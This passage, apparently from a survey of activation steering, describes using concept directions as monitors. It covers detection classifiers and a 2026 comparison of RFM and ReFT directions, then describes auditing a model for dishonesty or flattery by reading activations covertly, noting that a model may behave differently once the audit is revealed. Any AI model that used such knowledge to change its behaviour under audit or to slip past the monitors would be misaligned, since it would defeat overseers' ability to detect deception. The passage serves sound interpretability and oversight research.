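Researchers can also use a direction to monitor a model without steering it. Beaglehole and colleagues trained classifiers on their concept directions to detect hallucinations and toxic content, and found the classifiers more accurate than models that judged the output directly. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of direction on 11 detection tasks by measuring how far the last token's activation lay along each one. Directions from the Recursive Feature Machine detected concepts reliably, but those from ReFT, a family of methods that trains edits to the activations, did not, even though they came from training that produced good steering. ReFT-r1 had done much better at detection in AxBench, but its training explicitly includes detection.

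A developer auditing a model for dishonesty or flattery can read a direction in the model's activations without adding anything to the conversation. Telling the model to be honest would change the behavior under test, and any instruction that revealed the audit's purpose might too. The auditor could also subtract the direction and see whether the behavior disappears, but this test needs a control because steering lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Steering with a random vector of the same length, or with an unrelated feature such as the one for philosophy, would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.
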